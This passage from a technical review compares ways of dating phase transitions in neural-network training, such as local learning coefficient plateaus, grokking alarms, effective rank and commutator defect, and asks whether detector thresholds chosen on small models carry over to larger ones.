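| Regression | 1,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 2.50 |
| Regression | 40,000 | 34,500 | 5,500 | 1.16 |
| Regression | 126,000 | 106,100 | 19,900 | 1.19 |

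For the regression network, which boundaries match depends on how time is measured. With a tolerance of 6,000 steps, the boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 match, but the one at 126,000 does not. With a tolerance of 20%, which is a fixed distance in logarithmic time, the boundaries at 40,000 and 126,000 match, but the one at 1,000 does not. Either way, two of the network's four boundaries match. Neither tolerance is obviously right, because a gap of 1,500 steps is only 0.3% of this run but is longer than the whole first stage.

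The language model's two matches are more convincing. If the two output dates fell at random steps of the 50,000-step run, both would land within 700 steps of an LLC boundary only about 1% of the time. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the 700-step tolerance comes from the larger of the two gaps. Two of the model's four LLC boundaries matched no output date.

In the regression network, the LLC boundary at step 320,000 and an output date at step 168,900 also had no match. Hoogland and colleagues suggested that the output date marks a smaller stage inside LR4, and a looser plateau rule produced extra candidate boundaries. They may be right, but loosening the rule far enough could produce a boundary near almost any date.

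The choice of time scale also affects where the plateau rule places a boundary. The slope of the LLC against the logarithm of time is the ordinary slope multiplied by the step number, so a slope of exactly zero is zero on both scales. A pause in which the LLC keeps rising slowly is different. With $u$ for the step in thousands, suppose the LLC rises by

$$1 + 0.04\,(u-10)^2$$

per thousand steps. This slope is lowest at step 10,000. Multiplied by $u$, it has its low point at about step 8,300 instead. If 0.02 replaces 0.04, which makes the pause shallower, the slope against logarithmic time has no low point, and the rule finds no boundary.

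A logarithmic axis can also make a gradual change look abrupt by compressing the later steps. This is partly why *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* looked for its transition on a linear axis.

### The LLC and curvature

For the regression network, Hoogland and colleagues also tracked two measures of curvature, the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. They conclude that these measures failed to detect three of the four LLC boundaries, but this assumes that the Hessian measures are wrong wherever they differ from the LLC.

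The curvature and the LLC rose together early in LR2. The curvature began to fall around step 20,000, while the LLC kept rising until step 40,000. Both fell in the first part of LR3. The curvature began to rise again around step 120,000, but the LLC continued to fall.

The turn at step 120,000 is close to the LLC boundary at 126,000. The turn at step 20,000 has no LLC boundary near it, but around step 23,000 the network's gain from the later pairs in a sequence stopped growing. The Hessian may therefore reflect a real change that the plateau rule missed. One close match in one setup is weak evidence for this, but it is enough to question using the LLC as the reference.

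Verma compared the LLC with the spread of attention entropy across heads, which takes less compute to measure, at 11 checkpoints of a transformer trained on modular addition. The two measures had a correlation of 0.46, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.82, which is too wide to distinguish no relation from a strong one. Even a high correlation would not show that the measures give the same dates, because two curves can follow the same broad trend but turn most sharply at different steps.

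### Offset and scatter

With several seeds and one transition per run, experimenters can subtract one detector's date from the other's in each run. The average of these differences is the offset, and their standard deviation is the scatter. A known offset does little harm because experimenters can subtract it from later dates, but they can't correct scatter this way.

Golwala's eight multiplication runs contain a good example of each. The next table compares the alarm based on distances between representations with those based on the weight norm and the gradient.

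| Gap after the distance alarm | Range | Offset | Scatter | Within 500 steps | Within 500 after subtracting the offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-norm alarm | 700 to 2,200 | 1,400 | 430 | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Gradient alarm | −1,700 to 7,800 | 2,800 | 3,900 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

With a tolerance of 500 steps and no correction for the offset, the weight-norm and gradient alarms both disagree with the distance alarm in every run. Subtracting the offset shows that the weight-norm alarm follows the distance alarm quite closely, while the gradient alarm doesn't follow it at all.

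Agreement between detectors doesn't guarantee that their dates are right. In Golwala's single permutation run, the weight-norm and gradient alarms went off within 100 steps of each other, but more than 12,000 steps before the network grokked. Both alarms use the same baseline at step 3,000, which could make them go off at similar times even when grokking is far away.

### Several dates for one transition

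Mehendale and Chopra's transformers allow a more detailed comparison, because 29 seeds grokked and each run has a checkpoint every 250 steps. The next table gives dates relative to the step where held-out accuracy reached 95%. Restricted loss measures how well the Fourier circuit works alone, and excluded loss measures how much the network depends on it. "Directions needed" is the smallest number of a matrix's strongest directions that keeps the network's outputs within 10% of their original values.

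| Measurement | Event | Average date | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted loss | halfway down | −1,966 | 647 |
| Effective rank, feed-forward input weights | starts to fall | −1,888 | 992 |
| Excluded loss | halfway up | −1,026 | 646 |
| Directions needed, feed-forward input weights | halfway down | −862 | 503 |
| Directions needed, embedding | halfway down | +26 | 488 |
| Effective rank, feed-forward input weights | falls fastest | +905 | 506 |

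The dates span almost 2,900 steps, and those from effective rank alone cover nearly all of that range. Effective rank starts to fall shortly after restricted loss reaches its midpoint, but falls fastest long after the other events. The rule for turning a curve into a date therefore matters as much as the choice of measurement.

The date of the fastest fall still correlated with the 95% date across seeds, at 0.99. These detectors can therefore identify the same runs as grokking early or late, even though their dates for each run differ by about 900 steps. Every network had fitted its training data by step 250, so the fall was not simply a delayed effect of memorization.

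The correlation is so high partly because the grokking dates vary so much, with a standard deviation of 4,116 steps. If the standard deviation were only 297 steps, as in the same study's one-hidden-layer network, the same scatter of 506 steps would give a correlation of about 0.5. Reports of agreement should therefore give the scatter as well as the correlation.

The 15 held-out seeds provide a fair test of correcting for the offset because they weren't used to estimate it. The date of the fastest fall was within 500 steps of the 95% date in only five of them. Subtracting the original seeds' average lag of 964 steps raises that number to 11.

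The lag was roughly constant in steps. A regression of the rank date on the 95% date has a slope of 1.02, so the lag barely grows between networks that grok early and those that grok late. A lag of 905 steps is 14% of the time to grokking for a network that groks at step 6,500, but only 4% for one that groks at step 21,000. Linear time is therefore the better scale here, whereas Dong found a constant ratio between the dates of the two induction-circuit heads. Experimenters have to check whether a constant number of steps or a constant ratio fits their own transition.

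Checkpoint spacing explains little of the scatter, since rounding two dates to a 250-step grid adds only about 100 steps. It doesn't explain the lag either. Mehendale and Chopra tested their rule on artificial curves and found that it dates a gradual fall correctly but a sudden one up to two checkpoints early, so the rule would tend to understate the lag.

Weight decay may explain why the rank falls so late. The outputs stop depending on the surplus directions of the feed-forward input weights about 900 steps before the 95% date, but the directions remain in the matrix. Weight decay shrinks the weights by 0.1% per step, so a direction that the gradient no longer maintains takes about 700 steps to halve. This would naturally cause a lag of this order, although the study doesn't test it.

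Weight decay can also produce a false date. It shrinks the random starting weights to 2% of their size by step 4,000, which alone lowers the effective rank steeply in every network, whether or not it groks. A search for the fastest fall over the whole run could have picked out this early drop instead of the transition, so Mehendale and Chopra searched only after step 4,000.

### A fall in rank after the transition

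In the one-hidden-layer network, the effective rank began to fall 6,367 steps after the 95% date on average, and fell fastest 9,667 steps after it. The gap between the 95% date and the start of the fall varied by 3,248 steps, about 11 times as much as the 95% date itself varied between seeds. The rank date therefore contains almost no information about when a particular network groks.

Mehendale and Chopra traced this late fall in effective rank to the optimizer. AdamW divides each update by the recent size of the gradient plus a small constant. Long after grokking, the gradients are so small that the constant dominates, and AdamW behaves like plain gradient descent with an enormous learning rate. Roughly the strongest half of the weight matrix's directions then grow while the rest stay the same size, which lowers the effective rank.

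To test this, they took networks that had already grokked and continued training them from step 20,000 with different optimizer settings. The effective rank started at about 115 and ended anywhere from 95 to 118, rising under some settings. Since all these networks had grokked before the settings changed, the late fall in effective rank is a separate process, and a detector that dates it is not giving a late date for grokking.

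### Imposing low rank from the start

If low rank caused grokking, the late rank dates would be hard to explain, and imposing low rank early should make a network grok sooner. Mehendale and Chopra tested the second prediction by writing one weight matrix of the transformer as a product $AB$, whose inner dimension limits its rank. Writing a matrix this way changes how it trains even without a limit, so they compared the limited networks with networks whose product could have full rank. Each row below covers five seeds per matrix.

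| Highest possible rank | Feed-forward input weights: grokked | Average step | Embedding: grokked | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no limit | 5 | 14,100 | 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 | 14,350 | 1 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 | 16,312 | 4 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 | 16,417 | 0 | none |
| 8 | 1 | 12,500 | 0 | none |

The finished solution needs only about 13 directions in the feed-forward input weights and 8 in the embedding, so most of these rank limits are high enough to allow it. The limits still made grokking less reliable, and there is no clear sign that they made it faster. The averages leave out failed runs, and the lowest average for each matrix comes from a single successful run. The four embedding runs that grokked at rank 24 did so somewhat earlier than the full-rank runs, but the full-rank dates varied by nearly 6,000 steps.

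The one-hidden-layer network grokked at step 12,483 with an ordinary weight matrix, at step 1,667 with a full-rank product, and at step 4,133 with the product limited to rank 32. Using a product sped up grokking, and limiting its rank slowed it down. Without the full-rank comparison, the threefold speed-up from the ordinary matrix to the rank-32 product could be mistaken for an effect of low rank.

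A penalty that lowered the rank without using a product also delayed grokking in this network, from step 12,700 to 16,200. Together, these results are good evidence that imposing low rank in advance doesn't make grokking happen earlier. The natural fall in rank could still play a smaller role, because a network may need spare directions to reach the solution and benefit from losing them afterwards.

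### A disagreement about late collapse

Some networks lose their ability to generalize long after they have grokked, while their training accuracy stays perfect. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, call this "anti-grokking" and propose to detect it from the weights alone.

They compute the eigenvalues of $W^{\top}W$ for a weight matrix $W$ and fit a power law, $x^{-\alpha}$, to the density of large eigenvalues $x$. A low $\alpha$ indicates a heavy tail, meaning that a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest. Their main signal is the number of "correlation traps". To count these, they shuffle the entries of $W$, recompute the eigenvalues, and count those far larger than random-matrix theory predicts.

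An average exponent below 2 accompanied collapse in one network but appeared during grokking in another. In a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits without weight decay, the exponent fell from 4.0 before grokking to 2.9 near peak accuracy and 1.1 after the collapse. In Verma's transformer, trained on modular addition, it fell from 2.07 to 1.39 by epoch 500, when the network was grokking, and stayed low. An alarm set at 2 would have gone off thousands of epochs before the collapse, which had reduced held-out accuracy to 46% by epoch 20,000.

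Prakash and Martin's results differ between the digits and modular addition, which explains part of their disagreement with Verma. On modular addition, they found very heavy tails before the collapse, as Verma did. The papers still disagree about the collapse itself, where Prakash and Martin report that the exponent rises above 2 and Verma finds that it stays at about 1.5 or less. Verma's trace comes from one seed and 11 checkpoints, and Prakash and Martin warn that the exponent is hard to fit on this task. Verma also tracks only the exponent, so this comparison doesn't test the main signal.

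The trap count also gives an uncertain date. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), an earlier paper on the digits network, lists one trap in each of two layers at peak accuracy. After the collapse, the count averaged 7.5 in one layer and was still one in the other. An alarm that goes off at the first trap could therefore go off at peak accuracy, while one that requires several traps would depend on which layer it monitors.

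### Detector error or different parts of a transition

No published study appears to measure how often different detectors agree on a transition's date across a set of testbeds. Howe describes work by Hennick and Corlouer that tested spectral indicators in four settings, but it reports no lead times, false-alarm rates or comparisons with simpler methods. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) comes closer, although it compares alarms with a known date instead of with each other. It applied three standard change-point methods to several measurements of networks trained without labels, whose representations begin to deteriorate at a known epoch. Even the best combinations of method and measurement, chosen after seeing the results, raised an alarm within ten epochs of that date in only 9 of 26 declines.

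When two detectors give different dates, at least one may be wrong, or each may correctly date a different part of the transition. The transformer results favour the second explanation for restricted loss, excluded loss and effective rank, because their dates come in a stable order on average, the offset of the rank date appeared again on new seeds, and each measurement has a known relation to the circuit. A single date would hide that the circuit works well on its own before the network stops depending on its surplus directions.

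Golwala's gradient alarm is better explained by error. It came before the distance alarm in three runs and after it in five, even though all eight networks had the same architecture, task and settings. A real part of the transition could vary this much, but nobody has identified one that does.

We can't yet tell from the evidence whether the LLC and its alternatives give the same date. Barez and colleagues point out that detectors work at different levels of detail, so a measure of the whole network can miss a change that a measure of one capability finds. This makes unmatched boundaries easy to excuse. A detector should get credit for an extra boundary only if an independent measurement confirms the change, preferably on new seeds.

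Changing when the transition happens would be a stronger test than comparing more curves from ordinary runs. Experimenters could change weight decay to make modular-addition networks grok earlier or later, run several detectors on the same checkpoints, and see which dates move with grokking. They could also change the optimizer settings after grokking to find out whether a detector responds to the late fall in rank. If two detectors' dates stay in the same order, with little scatter, under both changes, the detectors are probably following the same transition. Their dates would still not be independent evidence if the detectors share a baseline or use the same weights.

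## Do settings chosen on small models carry over?

Every detector has settings, such as a threshold or a sampler's step size, and researchers usually choose them on a network small enough to train many times. On a large model, they can't check those settings against a known transition. They could reuse the numbers from the small network, repeat the procedure that produced them, or use knowledge of the mechanism to work out how the numbers should change. Reusing the numbers has worked least well so far.

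### What has to be set

The next table covers the plateau rule for the local learning coefficient (LLC) and the simpler alarms that compare a measurement with its own early values.

| Setting | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler step size | the estimate hasn't levelled off when the chain ends | the estimate explodes |
| Chain length | same as a small step size | only costs compute |
| Inverse temperature $\beta$ | the chain ignores shallow slopes in the loss | the gradient drowns out the noise, so chains must be longer |
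| Localization $\gamma$ | the chain escapes to lower loss | the estimate shrinks towards zero |
| Smoothing of the LLC curve | noise creates plateaus | short pauses disappear and stages merge |
| Plateau tolerance | the rule misses pauses in which the LLC still rises | extra boundaries appear |
| Baseline window | the alarm goes off soon after training starts | the alarm can't go off before an early transition |
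| Alarm multiplier | more false alarms | later alarms and more misses |

A poor setting can also create a boundary where the LLC doesn't change. Take the loss $aw^2$, which has an LLC of 1/2 for every positive $a$. With $t = n\beta$, the average estimate is

$$\frac{ta}{2ta + \gamma}.$$

If $\gamma = t$, this gives 0.08 for $a = 0.1$, 0.33 for $a = 1$ and 0.48 for $a = 10$. If training makes this valley a hundred times steeper, the estimate rises almost sixfold, and a plateau rule could wrongly count the rise as a stage. Only the ratio $\gamma/t$ matters here, so lowering $\beta$ distorts the estimate in the same way as raising $\gamma$.

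### Tuning the LLC estimator

Hoogland and colleagues chose their sampler settings by running a grid of step sizes, temperatures and localization strengths on the final checkpoint and plotting the running estimate against the number of sampler steps. These plots show the main failures, in which the estimate explodes, keeps climbing until the chain ends, or sinks as the chain finds better weights. Among the settings that avoided these failures, they preferred the weakest localization and the largest $\beta$ up to the default, $1/\log n$. They then checked the choice on some earlier checkpoints, because settings that work at the end of training can diverge near the beginning.

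They also found that the default temperature is impractical for large datasets. With a million examples, $n\beta$ would be about 72,000, and the sampler would need tiny steps. They suggest using the sampler's batch size $m$ in place of $n$, which gives about 22 for a batch of 100.

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) estimated the LLC of an agent that learns by trial and error. The table compares their settings with those for the two transformers.

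| Network | Chains × steps | Step size | $n\beta$ | Localization $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer language model | 20 × 200 | 0.001 | 22 | 100 |
| Regression transformer | 10 × 5,000 | 0.0003 | 67 | 67 |
| Reinforcement-learning agent | 5 × 6,000 | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 200 |

The step sizes aren't strictly comparable, because the agent's sampler rescales each weight's step. But the ratio $\gamma/(n\beta)$ also falls from about 4.6 to 0.2, so using one network's settings on another could bias the estimate badly. Even reusing them on the same network is uncertain, because Hoogland and colleagues' appendix lists the language model's localization strength as 100 in the text and 200 in a table.

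The procedure for choosing settings carried over better than the chosen values did. Elliott and colleagues looked for much the same failures but had to add one, in which a chain wanders far from the checkpoint and still returns a moderate-looking estimate. This can happen because an agent's regret, which is how far its average reward falls short of the best possible, can't get much worse than that of a typical untrained agent. Cross-entropy has no such ceiling, so this is less of a problem for language models.

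Hoogland and colleagues repeated their runs with different seeds, and only the last language-model stage varied. This is good evidence that one choice of settings works across seeds. Transfer across seeds is the easiest kind, because the architecture, data and optimizer stay the same. They used fewer chains on the repeat language-model runs to save compute, and the extra noise may have contributed to the additional boundaries in the last stage.

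They also reset the sampler's random seed at every checkpoint, so each estimate used the same noise and the same batches. This smooths the LLC curve, which makes its smoothness weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate. Varying the seeds made little difference except late in training, where those extra boundaries appeared. A new network may even need a different sampler, since the ranking of samplers on linear networks changed with the networks' size.

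### A threshold sweep in reinforcement learning

Elliott and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal on an 11 by 11 grid. In some episodes the goal is in the top-left corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere. In a typical training run, the agent first moves up or left with equal probability. Later it heads for the corner and passes through the goal if that is on the way. Finally, it goes straight to the goal, wherever that is.

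There are only 14,520 possible states, so they could calculate exactly how far the agent's behaviour was from each of these policies. They dated the start of a phase to when this distance fell below a fraction $\delta$ of its largest possible value, and chose $\delta = 0.15$. This threshold applies to the agent's policy, not to the LLC curve.

They then varied $\delta$. Above 0.16, the rule detected the corner-seeking phase too early, because the threshold was larger than the distance between that policy and the one before it. Below 0.05, it detected nothing in any run. Between 0.12 and 0.16, the time from the first phase to the corner-seeking phase changed by at most 10%, but at 0.085 it was up to 43% longer. The time from the corner-seeking phase to the last one varied less, by at most 25% for $\delta$ as low as 0.08.

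The chosen threshold of 0.15 works, but it is close to the upper limit, which depends on how different the two policies are. On another task, 0.15 could be too high. The rule of setting the threshold below the distance between the two policies could carry over, as long as researchers know the policies.

The same experiment partly tests the plateau rule. Across 25 seeds, the average LLC estimate was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, with rapid rises at the transitions. But in the last phase the estimate slowly fell again. The slope is zero at the peak, so the plateau rule would put a boundary there, even though the agent's policy hardly changed.

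This setting would also suit a direct test of transfer. A linear formula based on the share of random goals and the agent's planning horizon matched the time when the agent switched to seeking corners to within about 9%. An experimenter could fix a detector's threshold at one combination of goal share and horizon, then test whether it still works at combinations where the switch comes earlier or later.

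### Fitted thresholds on 466 grokking runs

Howe tested transfer on 466 grokking runs from two domains: transformers trained on modular arithmetic and simple image classifiers trained on handwritten digits. The runs included interventions, such as holding the weight norm fixed, that changed the time to grokking by up to a factor of about 100. Thresholds fitted in either domain failed in the other. Thresholds can also fail within a single domain, as when the residual alarm for modular addition did not go off on a new group of seeds.

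On the digits, Howe fitted alarms to ordinary runs and applied them to runs with interventions. An alarm based on the weight norm worked on the ordinary runs, but its median lead on the runs with interventions was zero. The interventions held the norm at values where ordinary networks never generalize, so the norm no longer showed how close a network was to grokking.

An alarm that combined several signals had a median lead of 10,400 steps on ordinary runs, or 60% of the delay. It too failed under the interventions, because it used features related to the norm to avoid false alarms. A simpler probe of the network's internal representations kept a lead of 4,400 to 16,400 steps, but it is prone to false alarms when networks that can't generalize develop similar representations.

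Howe then used knowledge of the mechanism to make a new rule, which goes off only if this probe passes its threshold and the norm is in a range where generalization is possible. Howe took this range from earlier experiments instead of fitting it to the ordinary runs. Under the same interventions, the rule had a median lead of 12,400 steps, or 53% of the delay, and missed no transitions.

This result is the best evidence that a mechanism can carry over where a fitted threshold can't. But the range came from earlier experiments on grokking in similar networks, so the result doesn't show that the rule would work on an unfamiliar task. It also comes only from the digits, because on modular arithmetic no alarm met Howe's limit on false alarms.

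Interventions can also make an alarm look better than it is. One alarm that used no labels had a lead of 34,200 steps in validation, but then raised false alarms on new negative runs. Howe found that it had mostly been detecting the intervention rather than the approach of grokking.

### A delay that scales with the run

Howe's work on induction heads produced a simpler rule for transfer, which is that the transition comes at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. The fixed delay failed when the learning rate or batch size changed, but the alarm still came at nearly the same fraction of the time to the transition. Across 80 runs, the median fraction was 0.843, with half of the runs between 0.825 and 0.865 and a full range of 0.739 to 0.898.

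Howe noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, so Howe tested it by fixing an interval of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step and then training five new networks at a learning rate that none of the earlier runs had used. All five transitions fell inside the interval, at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm step, and new negative runs set off no false alarms. With only five runs, the interval's true coverage could still be as low as 55%. The ratio of 1.241 that Dong found between the two induction-circuit heads in Pythia models is also inside the interval, but Dong used different thresholds to date the heads.

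The proportional rule gives a wider interval than the fixed delay. In Howe's original setup, a typical alarm came at about step 5,500, so the rule would forecast a transition between about step 6,100 and step 7,500. That interval is nearly 1,400 steps wide, compared with 300 for the fixed delay. A constant forecast, which predicts the same range for every network, would have had to be 1,750 steps wide to cover every transition in that setup, so the proportional rule is only slightly better there. It is useful when the training settings change, because a constant forecast could then miss every transition.

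Nobody knows why the fraction is about 0.84, or whether it would be the same for another skill or architecture. Howe suggests that skills compete for the gradient, but hasn't tested this.

### An alarm reused without changes

One alarm for grokking has kept the same numerical thresholds on very different tasks. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, based it on whether the order of two training steps matters. Starting from a checkpoint, Xu updates the weights on a random batch A and then on another batch B, and separately on B and then A. The commutator defect is

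$$\mathcal{D} = \frac{\|\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA}\|}{\|\eta g_A\|\,\|\eta g_B\|},$$

where $\theta_{AB}$ and $\theta_{BA}$ are the weights after the two orders, $\eta$ is the step size, and $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients on the two batches at the checkpoint. If the gradients were the same everywhere nearby, the order wouldn't matter and the defect would be zero. Xu therefore treats a large defect as a sign of curvature. The alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its baseline, which is the median of the first three measurements.

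On modular arithmetic, the alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps before held-out accuracy reached 90% in all 12 runs of the main experiment. Xu also trained networks on two more complicated operations, and they never generalized on either. In those runs the defect still rose to 30–50 times its baseline, far above the tenfold condition. The defect eventually rose more than 500-fold in every run that grokked, but the curves of the two groups overlapped early on, when a warning would be most useful.

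The defect can also rise without any change in curvature. Consider a single weight $w$ and two batches with losses $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-0.1)^2$. The curvature is 1 everywhere, and the defect works out to

$$\mathcal{D} = \frac{0.1}{|w|\,|w-0.1|}.$$

As $w$ moves from 1 to 0.3, the defect rises 15-fold, from 0.11 to 1.67, only because the gradients shrink. Gradients usually shrink as a network memorizes its training data, which might explain the rise in networks that never grok, although Xu didn't test this.

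*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* applied the same rule to two other tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the other task, it tracks how deeply brackets are nested. The study fitted a power law to the lead time,

$$\text{lead} \propto t_{\text{grok}}^{\,\alpha},$$

where $t_{\text{grok}}$ is the step at which the network groks. The exponent was 1.27 on modular arithmetic (43 runs), 1.18 on SCAN (11 runs) and 1.13 on brackets (14 runs). An exponent above 1 means that the lead is a larger share of the run in networks that grok late, and the study takes the three values as evidence of a universal property of grokking.

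A much simpler explanation is that the alarm's timing depends only weakly on when the network groks. In the SCAN runs, grokking came anywhere from step 1,700 to step 115,000, while all the alarms came between steps 700 and 3,000. An alarm that went off at step 1,000 in each of those 11 runs, whatever the network was doing, would give an exponent of 1.21. The power law also can't hold for long runs, because it eventually predicts a lead longer than the run. For the SCAN network that grokked at step 115,000, it gives a lead of about 140,000 steps.

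The alarm is therefore little help in predicting when a network will grok. Three SCAN networks trained at different learning rates all triggered it at step 1,000 but grokked at steps 1,800, 7,200 and 14,500. Howe's proportional rule would give all three the same forecast, which would be wrong for at least two.

The exponents are also somewhat fragile. The bracket exponent was 0.91 before the study added three more learning rates. The two studies also date grokking differently. The modular arithmetic study uses the first time accuracy crosses 90%, while the study of the new tasks requires three evaluations in a row at 98% or more. For one SCAN seed, the lead is 5,800 steps under this stricter definition but 2,300 if grokking is dated to when accuracy first reaches 95%.

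With the thresholds kept at 10 and 20, the alarm went off early in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked and did not go off in the other. That would be impressive if the alarm did not go off in networks that don't grok. The study reports no false positives in six runs without weight decay, but it counted the networks that grokked, not the ones that set off the alarm.

The defect's causal role didn't carry over either. Xu tried to cause grokking by pushing the weights in the direction of the defect. This had no effect on modular arithmetic. A similar push roughly halved the time to grokking on brackets, but on SCAN it stopped the network from grokking within its training budget. Restricting updates to a few directions delayed or prevented grokking in all three tasks. This evidence is less specific, because a severe enough restriction would slow almost any learning.

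### Weaker references in larger models

Few transition dates are known for large models, but the order of the transitions may be known. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked 91 small tasks in ten public models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Some tasks were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and others combined simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They dated each task to the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80%, then compared the order between every pair of models.

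The models learned the tasks in quite similar orders, with rank correlations averaging 0.81 and ranging from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came early, followed by changes of letter case, word forms and then translation. The agreement held even between models trained on different data. Tasks that a model never learned all tied for last place, so part of the agreement may come from tasks that were too hard for most of the models.

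The similarity dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues dated each task by when the model reached a fraction of its own best score. A weak model can reach most of its best score without being able to do the task, so this rule dates different events in different models. The fixed accuracy level carried over because it means the same thing in every model, which isn't true of a threshold on a weight norm or an LLC slope.

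An order is a much weaker reference than a date. If a detector dated every transition at twice the correct step, it would still get the order right. The checkpoints in this study were also about 20 billion tokens apart, which is too far apart to date a transition as early as induction, which the Pythia models learn within roughly the first 2 billion. The order is not strict either, since composite tasks came no earlier than their parts in only 54 of 76 cases. A detector that reversed one pair of tasks might therefore be right, but dates unrelated to the usual order would need a good explanation.

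Liu and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a composite task would develop, using the curves of tasks with similar internal representations. The predictions explained 68–84% of the variance on average, depending on the model. The method could provide an expected curve for a skill that nobody measured during training. It can't give advance warning, because it takes a task's representation from prompts the model already answers correctly.

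Researchers can also check whether parts of a known circuit appear in the expected order, as Howe did for the two induction-circuit heads. But public checkpoints are too far apart to test a ratio of 1.19.

For larger models, Howe recommends transferring the procedure instead of the numbers. Developers would identify a component that forms before the skill, combine it with an early sign in the model's behaviour, and measure the usual ratio between alarm and transition on several seeds. They would also do training runs in which the skill can't form, and repeat the calibration after any change that could alter the pace of training. Most of this is possible at moderate sizes. At the largest sizes, developers typically have one run and no matching run in which the skill is blocked, and for most skills nobody has yet found a component that forms first.
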